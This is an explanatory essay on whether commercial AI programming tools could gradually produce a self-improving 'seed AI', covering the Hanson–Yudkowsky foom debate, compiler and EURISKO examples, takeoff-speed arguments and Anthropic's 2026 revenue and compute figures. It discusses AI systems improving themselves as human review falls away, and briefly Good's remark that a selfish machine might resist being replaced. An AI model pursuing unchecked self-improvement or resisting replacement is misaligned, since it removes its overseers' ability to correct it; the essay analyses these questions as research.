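# Whether commercial AI programming tools could lead to seed AI

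## What seed AI means and what the question asks

Seed AI is an artificial intelligence (AI) that can understand and improve its own design, so that each improvement helps it make the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, coined the term in the late 1990s for a system that he hoped people would build on purpose. Since then, companies have built a large business on AI programming tools, such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, which write, correct and test software. AI systems are partly software, so a company that improves its programming tool every few months also gives its own engineers a better tool for writing the next version. The question is whether this could lead, by small steps, to a seed AI that nobody set out to make.

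The answer depends both on what happens inside software companies and AI laboratories and on what counts as a system improving itself.

### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's term

The idea of machines designing ever better machines is older than the term "seed AI." The British statistician I. J. Good published its best-known form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which some bibliographies date to 1966. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the machine would be the last invention people need make only if it were "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. The mathematician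 and novelist Vernor Vinge included this condition when he quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but many later quotations omit it.

Good's argument rests mostly on his definition, since a machine that is better than everyone at everything is also better at designing machines. The argument leaves open how anyone would build the first such machine and how much better the second would be. If each improvement were half the size of the previous one, every machine would design a better machine, but no explosion would follow.

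In an earlier version of the idea, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) started with a less intelligent machine. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. From there, at many times the expense, engineers could reach a human baby, and for a little more, a baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed this would happen in 1978. Good also remarked that better programming techniques were already speeding up work on AI more than better computers were, an early and modest form of the idea that programming tools matter. He allowed that machines might hit a ceiling and end up "merely fantastically useful" for jobs such as retrieving information and translating, though he thought it more likely than not that no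 such ceiling existed. Today, the main alternative to seed AI is still a product that is very useful and sells well but does not design its own successor.

Yudkowsky was using his term by September 1998, when he announced a half-finished draft called *Coding a Transhuman AI*, with a chapter headed "Seed AIs", in a mailing-list message (1998). *Re: AI* (1999), his reply to a sceptic on the same list, defined a seed AI more fully as one that "understands its own source code, and is capable of rewriting that source code", and can also rewrite its architecture. In this definition, the AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses its new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can create new infrastructure through nanotechnology. Recursive self-improvement is the general name for such a process, in which an AI's improvements make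 it, or its successor, better at producing further improvements.

The sceptic asked what "understands" in that definition could mean for a program. In *Re: seed AI* (1999) Yudkowsky pointed him to a four-part account, which he summarised in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999). A program must represent the parts of a thing, notice simple facts about them, understand how those facts serve a purpose, and invent, which means starting from a goal and creating a design to meet it. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives an example. Programmers can build a stack, a store in which the last item in is the first out, in two different ways, and a program with some understanding would see what the two have in common. An optimising compiler, which translates a programmer's code into fast machine instructions, rewrites code without any grasp of what the code is for, and he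 put it at the bottom of his scale. He insisted that seed AI was not a way around the problem of general intelligence, because self-improvement helps only once a system has some intelligence to apply. Earlier, in *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), he had said that a seed AI's main bottleneck would probably be understanding its own architecture, and he expected a sharp jump after that rather than a steady rise. The later entry on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, puts more stress on the absence of people, describing a seed AI as rewriting its own source code "without human intervention".

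Commercial programming tools became part of the discussion of seed AI almost at once. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky proposed to start an AI industry whose product would be "a quiet, behind-the-scenes programming tool". Cheaper software development would give companies a profit motive to adopt and improve the AI, and an AI that worked on source code would be a step towards one that could work on itself. He expected even a late version to optimise superbly but lack the creativity for wholly new designs, so he left the last step to seed AI to a dedicated research project. In a note added after he founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he called the industry possibly unnecessary, and by 2002 he thought tool-level AI "highly overrated" as a step towards anything more complex. The question here is whether the industry could produce a seed AI without a dedicated project, which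 is close to what the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008.

### Three readings of "improves itself"

On the narrowest reading, a seed AI is any program that rewrites its own code. Such programs are common, and most have little bearing on the argument. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite themselves to escape detection without becoming more capable. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes an optimising compiler that someone runs on its own source code. To use illustrative figures, the first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gain falls to zero. The faster compiler still applies the same optimisations, so it runs out of things to change, and it could never design a better AI. Early writers on seed AI did not treat self-editing as the decisive step either.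 The three-stage outline in *Milestones for GISAI*, a message in the SL4 mailing list archive, puts "unintelligent self-modification" in the first stage, long before any takeoff.

On a second reading, a seed AI is a successor-building AI, which can design and train a better AI without human help. Suppose a laboratory's system chose the training data, designed and ran the experiments, and trained a new model that beat it at all of those jobs, while its own code stayed the same. The system would not qualify under the first reading, but it is much closer than the compiler to what worried Good. He recognized the difference in 1962, when he noted that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. Over time, self-improvement can become hard to distinguish from building a successor. Yampolskiy points out that after enough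 rewriting, most of the original code is gone, and one might as well describe the system as trying to create a different and better one.

On the loosest reading, seed AI is a team of people and AI tools that together keep improving the tools. For example, engineers might use a coding assistant to write data-processing code for the next model. They pick the tasks and decide which suggestions to keep, the assistant never touches its own code, and the work stops when the engineers go home. So the assistant is neither a self-editing program nor an AI that builds its successor, although each release makes the next one easier. Yampolskiy classes this as "indirect" improvement and doubts that it counts as self-improvement at all while the scientists themselves remain unenhanced.

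That seems too strict here, because any gradual path would have to begin with the team. Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization* more usefully distinguishes weakly from strongly self-improving processes. In a weakly self-improving process, a constant improver works on a growing stock of material, as human brains have done with human culture. In a strongly self-improving one, the improver gets better too. A team with improving tools falls in between, since half of the improver, the tools, is changing. Yudkowsky also sketched stages in the balance between programmers and AI. In one of them, the AI does a significant part of the work, but progress still comes almost entirely from the programmers' creativity. A company could have AI write nearly all of its code and still be at that stage, so the share of machine-written code is, by itself, a poor sign of how near seed AI is.

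### What a coding agent consists of

Yudkowsky wrote before coding agents existed, but they now fill the role of the programming tool he described. A coding agent is a language model set up to read, write, run and test code over many steps.

The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that the model learned in training. During training, a computer shows the model a piece of text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual continuation, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this over vast amounts of text produces a model that can continue both sentences and programs. Further rounds of training reward it for finishing tasks correctly. Programmers don't write the weights, and nobody can read them the way they would read code.

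The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model. It consists of the model's instructions, its tools, its memory of earlier steps and the loop that calls it repeatedly. When a customer reports a bug, for example, the scaffold sends the report to the model, the model replies with a request to open a file, and the scaffold opens it and sends back the contents. The model proposes a change, and the scaffold applies it and runs the tests, which are small programs that check whether the software gives the right output. If a test fails, the scaffold sends the error message back to the model and the loop runs again. The test results can also serve as an automatic score in training.

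An engineer can change a scaffold like any other program, rewriting an instruction or adding a tool in an afternoon, testing it on sample tasks and undoing it if the results get worse. An agent can do the same, and researchers have already built agents that edit their own scaffolds. These edits affect what information the model gets and how many attempts it has, but they don't change its weights, which hold what it learned in training. Producing new weights requires data, many trial experiments and a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train models, run them and carry out experiments. A large training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. A toolmaker, a company that sells programming tools, may train no models itself and instead rent one from a frontier laboratory, a company that trains the most capable models. Such a toolmaker can improve only the scaffold.

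This fits the 1999 definition poorly. An agent could understand every line of its own source code and still know very little about where its ability comes from, since most of that ability is in the weights. But the researchers who train better models every year do not understand the weights either. They understand the training process and measure the results. One possible obstacle Yampolskiy lists is that a system may always be too complex for itself to understand, much as a squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works. For an AI that builds its successor, that obstacle now looks less serious, because the AI would need to match the researchers, who manage without full understanding.

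### Task speed-up, uplift and acceleration

Reports that AI makes work "twice as fast" can refer to any of three quantities. Task speed-up is how many times faster someone finishes one task with AI. Uplift is how many times more a worker produces over the whole job with AI than without it. Acceleration is how many times faster AI capability improves than it did in an earlier period.

A researcher might work 40 hours a week, spending 16 hours writing code and 24 hours reading, planning and talking to colleagues. If a new tool makes the coding four times faster, it takes 4 hours, and the task speed-up is 4. The same week's output then takes 28 hours instead of 40. If the researcher fills the spare time with the same mix of work, the uplift is 40/28, or about 1.4.

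Now suppose each step forward at the laboratory used to take 30 days: 10 days of researchers' work, then 20 days of experiments on its chips. With everyone's uplift at 1.4, the researchers' work shrinks to about 7 days. The chips run no faster, so the step takes about 27 days, and the acceleration is 30/27, or about 1.1.

The same tool has thus produced a fourfold speed-up and an 11% faster rate of progress. The split between people and chips is invented, and a real laboratory might do better, for instance if researchers used the saved time to choose experiments more carefully. It might also do worse if the easy discoveries ran out, since progress could then slow while uplift kept rising. Acceleration alone does not show that AI caused it, because other changes, such as buying more chips, can also speed up progress.

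### The path as five claims

For commercial tools to lead to seed AI, the following would have to hold.

1. Sales of programming tools produce better tools. The money and the experience of serving customers have to go into capability, when a company could as easily spend them on lower prices or marketing.
2. Better tools speed up software work as a whole. They may not, if programmers lose the hours they save to checking what the tool wrote.
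3. Skill at coding carries over to AI research and development, which covers all the work of making better AI: ideas, code, data, experiments, training runs and evaluation. A test can show that a program works. Whether an experiment deserves a month of compute is a different kind of judgement.
4. The gains compound, so that each improvement makes the next one easier by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding it. The compiler that runs on its own code fails at exactly this point.
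5. Human work becomes dispensable. People might instead keep some small part of the job that the AI cannot do, and that part would then set the pace.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. Tools might speed up programming enormously but contribute little to research, or gains might compound for years while people still make the important decisions. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole path would have about a 33% chance. Even if an early claim were false, that would not rule out seed AI, since a laboratory with rich investors could pursue it deliberately without ever selling a programming tool.

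How many of the five claims must be true depends on what "seed AI" means. If it means a self-editing program, none of them must be true, as the compiler example shows. If it means a human-AI team, the first two must be true for the process to start, and the third and fourth for it to amount to more than ordinary technical progress. All five must be true only if it means an AI that grew out of commercial tools and builds its own successor.

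## The first arguments: tool companies, compilers and gradual automation

In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson presented the idea of self-improving tools as a business plan and asked whether anyone should invest in it. His post began several weeks of debate with Yudkowsky, then his co-blogger, about whether an AI could improve itself very fast in one place, an event they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

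### A company whose tools improve one another

Tool companies use tools themselves. Hanson said that one type of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other. This aid can be circular, as when a better lathe helps make a better gear cutter, which helps make the next lathe. When the circle is short and the aid is strong, a whole set of tools can improve quickly for a time, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms soon end, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

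Hanson then imagined a company, UberTool Corp, that plans to start a storm on purpose. It picks a promising set of tools, spends millions on them, and uses each improved version to improve the others. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps the main improvements for its own developers. Once its costs are far below everyone else's, it enters the market and takes over most industries. Hanson noted that a prize that large might tempt a venture capitalist even if the chance of success were tiny, and he asked what would convince one that there was even a tiny chance.

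Hanson left the question to his readers, but the plan has premises that an investor could test. The improved tools must be better at improving tools, not just at doing what customers want. The gains must continue, although they ran out in most earlier bursts of tool improvement. The company must do most of the improving itself and keep its rivals from getting what it learns. Growing sales would show none of this. Better evidence would be a team of fixed size, working mostly with its own tools, that needed twelve months for one version, nine for the next and seven for the one after.

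Yudkowsky set a higher standard for the company, which would need an innovation of the same order as animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, though he thought farming was too low. He also said he would distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows and return on investment, because people who believed in such a plan would not talk that way.

A company that sells its programming tool departs from Hanson's plan because every customer, including rivals, gets the improvements too. One toolmaker is therefore unlikely to secretly get ahead of the rest of the world. But the tools can still get better at improving tools, and revenue from customers may help. Hanson was asking mainly about a takeover by one firm, so someone could reject the UberTool scenario and still think the industry as a whole might produce a seed AI.

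### Why Engelbart's team did not take off

Hanson's nearest real example was Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse. In a 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart proposed to build computer tools that would help people solve complex problems, including how to build better tools. He led a skilled team that worked on this plan for years. In 1968 he demonstrated a mouse, linked text, email and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart never claimed that his group might take over the world, but Hanson thought the conditions looked perfect for a takeoff and asked what odds would have been reasonable.

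Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Two days after raising the example, Hanson observed in *Friendly Teams* that the tools did not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. He doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have changed much. In his view, a good tool needs a few key ideas and thousands of small ones, and the small ones usually build up in a large community of people who make and use such tools.

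The computer scientist Alan Kay thought Engelbart's tools were too hard to learn. *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision* (2013) quotes his remark that Engelbart was trying to make a violin, and that most people don't want to learn the violin. That may explain why the public did not take up Engelbart's system, but not why his own staff, who did learn it, failed to make rapid progress.

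Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's tools helped with too little of the work. Engelbart had praised the ease of cutting and pasting text on a screen. If he overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing is dealing with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% becomes 2%, because the computer doesn't help the writer think of something to say. The company loses more of the gain because it depends on technical progress made elsewhere. If it creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making its own developers 50% more productive raises its rate of progress by half a per cent.

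Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky believed that modern computers had made an office worker only 10% more productive than one with the tools of the 1950s. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only the gains that people could put back into making better tools, and that most office work contributes nothing to making them. He doubted that computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

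If Yudkowsky's explanation is right, Engelbart's failure offers limited reassurance about coding agents, because an agent that designs a program and finds its own mistakes does some of the thinking that the mouse left to people. Yudkowsky conceded that if each click of the mouse had raised its user's IQ by one point, "we would have had a situation on our hands". If Hanson is right, a cleverer tool still needs thousands of small lessons from its users. A company that sells its tool to many customers gives up UberTool's secrecy, but it could get those lessons more easily than Engelbart's laboratory did.

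### The compiler that compiles itself

Yudkowsky's example of an improvement loop that stops was the self-compiling compiler, which Yampolskiy also describes. Suppose an optimising compiler makes any program 20% faster and needs 60 seconds to translate its own source code. Running it on that source code produces a new copy that does the same job in 50 seconds. When the new copy translates the same source code, it produces a file identical to itself, so the second round gains nothing. If the gain had repeated, ten rounds would have made the compiler about six times as fast.

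He noticed an exception to his argument. Some compilers could search through so many possible optimisations that they would run out of time before finishing. A faster copy of such a compiler would get through more of the search. For simplicity, he assumed that the gain is proportional to the amount of searching. The first round yields a compiler 20% faster than the original. It searches 1.2 times as much in the same time, so the next version is 24% faster than the original, and the one after that 24.8%. Each round adds a fifth of what the previous round added, so the total never passes 25%.

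Yudkowsky described such loops with a number, k, borrowed from nuclear physics, where it is the number of further fissions each fission causes. In the searching compiler, each unit of improvement leads to 0.2 units in the next round, so k is 0.2. If the first gain is 20% and k is below 1, the total gain is 20% divided by (1 − k), which is 40% when k is 0.5 and 200% when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the additions don't shrink and the total grows without limit.

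On 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky concluded that a process capable of improving other processes should either fizzle out or explode when applied to itself. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the chance of anything resembling human-scale progress "unbelievably low". In his view, only a very particular law of diminishing returns could keep the loop between the two outcomes.

The commenter Phil Goetz called this the most important and controversial claim in the post and asked for better support. He argued that research confined to one subject tends to need exponentially more resources for each equal step of progress, and gave faster computer chips as an example. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had produced human brains without such a slowdown, even though it has no foresight.

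The argument also leaves out how long a round takes. If k is 1.1, each round adds 10% more than the last, and in theory the total grows without limit. A compiler might finish a round in a minute. But if each round means training a new model and takes a year, the yearly additions double only about every seven years, which would look like steady progress to people living through it. A loop can therefore exceed Yudkowsky's threshold for explosive growth and still run at a human pace for a long time.

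### EURISKO and the missing insight

Unlike a compiler, EURISKO, a program that the American AI researcher Douglas Lenat built around 1980, could alter the way it looked for improvements. It used heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what to try next. Some helped it design circuits, or fleets for a space war game called Traveller. Others suggested new heuristics and could work on any heuristic, including themselves. For example, EURISKO began with the advice to investigate extreme cases and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. According to Lenat, most of the conceptual effort went into finding a notation in which heuristics could usefully change themselves without constantly breaking.

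EURISKO became champion at Traveller without having played a human before. Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. Its improvements led to a few more improvements, then to fewer, and eventually to none. Lenat helped it prune its heuristics, but he could not get it to improve any further.

Yudkowsky concluded that both programs lacked what he called insight, the abstract knowledge that lets a person skip most possibilities and look where a good answer is likely to be. The compiler was already at the bottom of his 2002 scale of understanding. EURISKO could rewrite the rules that rewrote its rules, but this was of little use because it understood its own workings poorly and chose its changes almost blindly or by simple procedures.

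The evidence from EURISKO is thin. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a 2009 LessWrong post, complained that nobody had confirmed Lenat's results or seriously tried to, and cited Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it. Since Lenat pruned the rules himself, outsiders cannot tell how much of the success was his. The same doubt weakens Yudkowsky's use of EURISKO, because the program may never have improved itself much, in which case it would be little evidence about why self-improvement stops.

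Lenat decided that the field had found most of the big ideas and that progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge. He went on to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts by hand. Hanson took the same lesson from EURISKO in an argument with Yudkowsky in September 1998. If half a dozen big insights explained most progress in AI, he wrote, someone could put them on one page, and whoever understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Yudkowsky replied that the essential idea of general relativity fits in two sentences that still take years to understand. He thought Lenat was wrong and cited Cyc's lack of progress. Hanson and Yudkowsky had the same disagreement about Engelbart ten years later.

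### Tyler's case for gradual automation

Tim Tyler, a programmer who had worked on refactoring tools, argued in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* (2008) that the explosion everyone in this debate was waiting for had already begun. In his view, it requires only an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm, not a machine that outdoes every person, which was Good's condition. People and their machines together already form such a system, and nobody could design a modern processor without a computer. Individual brains stay the same, but the networks of people and machines that do the designing keep improving.

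Tyler's evidence came from ordinary programming tools. Software had taken over much of the work of refactoring, which means rearranging code to make it easier to read and change without altering what it does. Tyler said it "massively speeds up" production. When he started out, he wrote machine code for a computer with 32 kilobytes of memory, most of it reserved for the screen, and spent much of his time saving space. High-level languages had since removed that burden by letting programmers write something closer to mathematics or English, which a compiler turns into machine instructions. Other programs found errors and ran tests automatically.

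Tyler expected people to leave the process in the same piecemeal way. Machine "code wizards" would be writing most of the code before anyone let them work alone. People would keep reviewing the code for a while, then review it less often as their confidence grew. Progress would already be rapid by then, so he thought removing the last slow humans would probably not cause a sudden jump.

The arithmetic of reviews only partly supports him. Suppose a change to a program takes nine hours to write and one hour to review. If a machine cuts the writing to six minutes, the change takes 66 minutes, about a ninth of the original time. If the company then stops reviewing, the time falls to six minutes, a further elevenfold gain from removing the last human work. If it instead reviews every second change, then every tenth, then none, the average falls from 66 minutes to 36, then 12, then six. Smooth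 progress therefore depends on people giving up reviews slowly, and a company in a hurry might stop reviewing within a week.

Yudkowsky and Tyler argued about this in blog comments in December 2008. Yudkowsky accused Tyler of having read the compiler example, forgotten it, and then raised it as his own objection. Tyler pointed out that his essay dated from February and Yudkowsky's post from November. He also preferred refactoring as the example, because programmers repeatedly refactor a growing body of code, whereas there is little point in compiling a compiled program many times. He also objected to the idea that a machine either has insight or lacks it. In his experience with refactoring tools, machines had gained an understanding of code in thousands or even millions of tiny steps, with no hint of a sudden gain. One reader replied that the machines had not written the code for any of those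 steps, and that the situation would look different if they wrote it faster than people.

Some of the disagreement was about the term "self-improving". Yudkowsky complained that people applied it to humanity and then assumed that an AI rewriting its own code would be more of the same. He thought that inventing farming, which feeds more inventors, was different from directly rewriting the machinery of thought, and that people should admit this before arguing about how similar the results would be. Not all later writers have kept this distinction. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" even where people still do almost all of the work. Tyler was right that a human-AI team can improve its own tools, but that alone does not establish how fast the team will progress or whether it can do without its human members.

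In March 2010, the economist Karl Smith asked LessWrong readers to check an essay on economics and technology. In it, he wrote that programs could rewrite themselves to run faster but could not make themselves better at rewriting themselves. Tyler asked whether he meant that they could not do it alone. Refactoring programs speed up their own development, Tyler said, because programmers often use them to improve the tools' own source code. This was partial automation, but he still counted it as very significant progress.

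Smith asked how deep the recursion went, how much the tools helped, and whether the results could speed up other programs. Tyler answered that refactoring tools were indispensable to most Java programmers, and that many had found their productivity "increased dramatically" when the popular programming environment Eclipse included them. The tools helped less with C and C++, where a separate step rewrites the program's text before it is compiled, which makes refactoring harder to automate. He did not think recursion was a helpful description of any of this. He compared refactoring tools to compilers, which had automated the writing of machine instructions, and to unit tests, which had automated testing.

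Tyler could show that the tools helped to improve themselves, but he didn't estimate how much one improvement sped up the next. If refactoring made programmers 30% more productive and they spent a tenth of their time on programming tools, the software industry might gain a lot while little of that gain went back into improving the tools. Without such an estimate, his example is as consistent with a k of 0.1 as with an intelligence explosion.

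### Christiano, Yudkowsky and Drexler

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an AI that is great at self-improvement, someone will build one that is mediocre at it, because many developers will be trying and a mediocre one will already be worth using. By the time the great one arrives, he argued, weaker systems will have sped up research and changed the economy. This case for gradual change does not depend on counting civilisation as a self-improving system. Christiano stressed that his "slow" takeoff means faster progress in the years before the great one arrives, because the weaker systems have their effects early.

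In a written debate with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky replied by accepting that worse versions come first but doubting that they must matter much. He argued that the ancestors of humans were presumably a little worse than humans at language and planning, but they did not build a slightly worse industrial civilisation. He also expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep weaker AI systems from transforming the economy before much stronger ones appeared.

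In the compiler example, a first gain of 20% leads to a total gain of 200% if k is 0.9 and 2,000% if k is 0.99, but the total has no limit if k is 1.01. Yudkowsky can say that the last small step matters most, while Christiano can say that a system at 0.99 is already remarkable and that its owners would hardly leave it unused. Both are correct, and their dispute is about how long developers would take to get from 0.9 to 1.1. If it takes five years, the world will see the weaker systems at work, but if it takes a month, hardly anyone will have used them.

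The main evidence from nature is also disputed. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet people can build things that no chimpanzee can. He inferred that a modest change in design can have enormous effects. Christiano answered that chimpanzees are bad at technology partly because evolution was not selecting for it, whereas AI developers select for useful work from the start and should find the useful abilities earlier. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson said that human language and culture seemed to have come from several modest improvements to the brain. He added that evidence of an important architectural difference between human and other primate brains would influence his view.

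Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether there would be a single self-improver. Tyler's essay mentions a talk in which Drexler asked for proof that an intelligent self-improving system could exist, and Tyler offered civilisation as an example. Drexler's account in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is closer to Tyler's example than to Yudkowsky's seed AI. He described AI development as a set of tasks, such as preparing data, proposing designs, and training and testing models, which separate AI services could take over one at a time. Each service's output would help developers improve the others, so AI development as a whole could become recursive and very fast without any program modifying itself.

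Drexler also saw this as a reason to think that people could stay in charge, since each service would do a limited job and people could decide how to combine them. His account fits the commercial path well, because companies automate tasks when doing so is profitable. Its weak point is the assumption that the services stay separate. A customer who has to connect twenty specialised programs may prefer to give the whole project to one agent, and the coding agents on sale already combine several jobs in a single loop. But an agent that handles a whole project does not have to change its own weights. Drexler's central point, that AI development as a whole can improve itself without any single system doing so, therefore holds even if the services merge.

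### Predictions that evidence can check

Much of what has happened since 2008 fits the views of both camps. Yudkowsky wrote that a new AI would be like a baby, and that its programmers would have to push it along with their own ideas until its improvements to itself were large enough to lead to others. Both he and Tyler would therefore have predicted years of steady, human-driven improvement in programming tools. The camps disagree about what happens when the human share of the work becomes small.

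In 2008, Yudkowsky defined a fast takeoff as one that lasts weeks or hours, and he expected it to happen in one project. When Hanson raised the case of a two-year takeoff that outsiders might notice halfway through, Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for that long was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Christiano's prediction is easier to check. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years, so a four-year doubling would be unmistakable.

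In the 2019 interview, Hanson said that innovation consists mostly of many small advances, with an occasional bigger one. He cited the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives since about 1800, where the largest jumps make up a small part of the total change. He expected AI to follow the same pattern, with most of the value in tools that are not fully general, and he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Language models already count against his prediction about specialised tools, since a single model can write a program, translate a letter and explain a contract. Testing his prediction about small steps would require measuring how much of the progress in AI came from its few largest jumps.

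The LessWrong entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* held that systems not designed to improve themselves, such as neural networks or Cyc, would have a harder time doing so. Cyc never came close to improving itself. Neural networks have done much better than the entry suggests, at least at writing the software around themselves. The language models in coding agents are neural networks, while nobody has built a hand-designed seed AI. The entry may still be right about neural networks' weights, which remain far harder to revise than code.

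In 2008, a reader also asked Yudkowsky how likely it was that the first AI to take off would be one built for some other purpose, which would include a commercial tool. He thought the probability "pretty small", because he already knew of many people who wanted to cause a takeoff deliberately. His answer was reasonable at the time, but it assumed that the people selling useful products and the people trying to build a self-improving AI were different people. When a frontier laboratory sells a coding agent and also uses it to develop the next model, the two purposes are hard to tell apart.

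One bet between the camps has been settled. In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky gave odds that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano eventually said 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Taken at face value, the result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of two. It shows that progress in mathematics was faster than either man thought likely, but it is little evidence of whether that progress came from AI improving AI.

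Tyler's prediction is easiest to test at the companies that make the tools. If he is right, people will gradually review a smaller share of changes, and the time needed for a given improvement will shrink along with it. If there is a threshold instead, the share of machine-written code might rise for years with little effect on the pace of improvement, which would then jump once the machines could choose and check their own improvements. To tell these apart, an observer would need three figures from the same company over several years: the share of changes that people still review, the hours they spend reviewing them, and the time between improvements of equal size.

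## How selling programming tools pays for and trains better ones

Hanson's UberTool would have needed investors to pay for years of secret work before it sold anything. A company that sells a programming tool collects money from the start and spends part of it on compute. It also gets a record of which suggested edits programmers kept and which they threw away. The company trains its next model on that record and on tasks that automatic tests can score. If the new model is better, more programmers pay for it.

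### From revenue to compute

The best-documented case is Anthropic, the frontier laboratory that makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. It had to publish its accounts before its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including $16.96 billion in the third quarter. American rules require an outside audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus, which here cover the figures up to 2025, but companies usually publish interim results, such as those for 2026, unaudited.

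More than half of this money goes on compute. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of revenue. That was down from 201% a year earlier, when revenue covered only about half of these costs. Costs then rose to about $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026), and Anthropic went from an operating profit to a loss. The company blamed much of the loss on $5 billion of compute secured at short notice, at a much higher price than under long contracts.

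These totals combine the compute that trains new models with the compute that answers customers' requests, which brings in money but doesn't train models. If a laboratory doubles its sales and spends all the new income on chips to serve the new customers, its research has not sped up. Revenue growth therefore overstates how fast the research budget grows, and the combined figures don't show by how much.

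Customers also don't provide all the money. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure and some running to 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, a year's revenue would be about $68 billion, which would not cover those payments even before salaries.

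Investors are covering the gap because they expect sales to keep growing. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that the company's public share sale raised $81.3 billion, though some of the shares on offer belonged to existing shareholders. A private sale added $26 billion from business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Some of those partners also sell Anthropic its compute. Investors' confidence lets Anthropic buy chips years before customers have paid for them. Without that confidence, it could have to cut its research even while its sales are rising.

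### How much of the income comes from coding

Press coverage of Anthropic's filings gives no audited figure for revenue from coding alone. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) attributes much of the company's growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, without separating the two. The closest available figure is in Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), which reports that in February 2026 Claude Code had a run-rate of over $2.5 billion, out of $14 billion for the whole company. A run-rate is an unaudited figure that scales up a short period's sales to a full year.

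On those figures, Claude Code brought in about 18% of revenue, but coding overall must have brought in more. Many programmers use Claude inside another company's product, and that company pays Anthropic to use its API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that pay-per-use API sales make up 75–85% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue and consumer subscriptions only 5%, as 许 reported in *SemiAnalysis：Anthropic三季度利润将突破10亿美元*. The firm's estimates deserve some caution because it also expected Anthropic to make a $1 billion profit in the third quarter, but Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million.

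A market estimate suggests that coding brings in a larger share of Anthropic's revenue. Rojas (2026) reported in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that two companies receive 70% of what businesses spend on AI coding, and that the leader receives more than half. If the leader is Anthropic, it earns more than $17 billion a year from coding. Its 2026 revenue would be about $50 billion if the fourth quarter matched the third, so coding would account for at least a third.

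OpenAI, the laboratory behind ChatGPT, depends less on business customers. SemiAnalysis estimated that consumers accounted for about 40% of its annualised revenue in early 2026. A source told Reuters that the total had reached $50 billion by October, but that figure is for investors and does not separate coding either.

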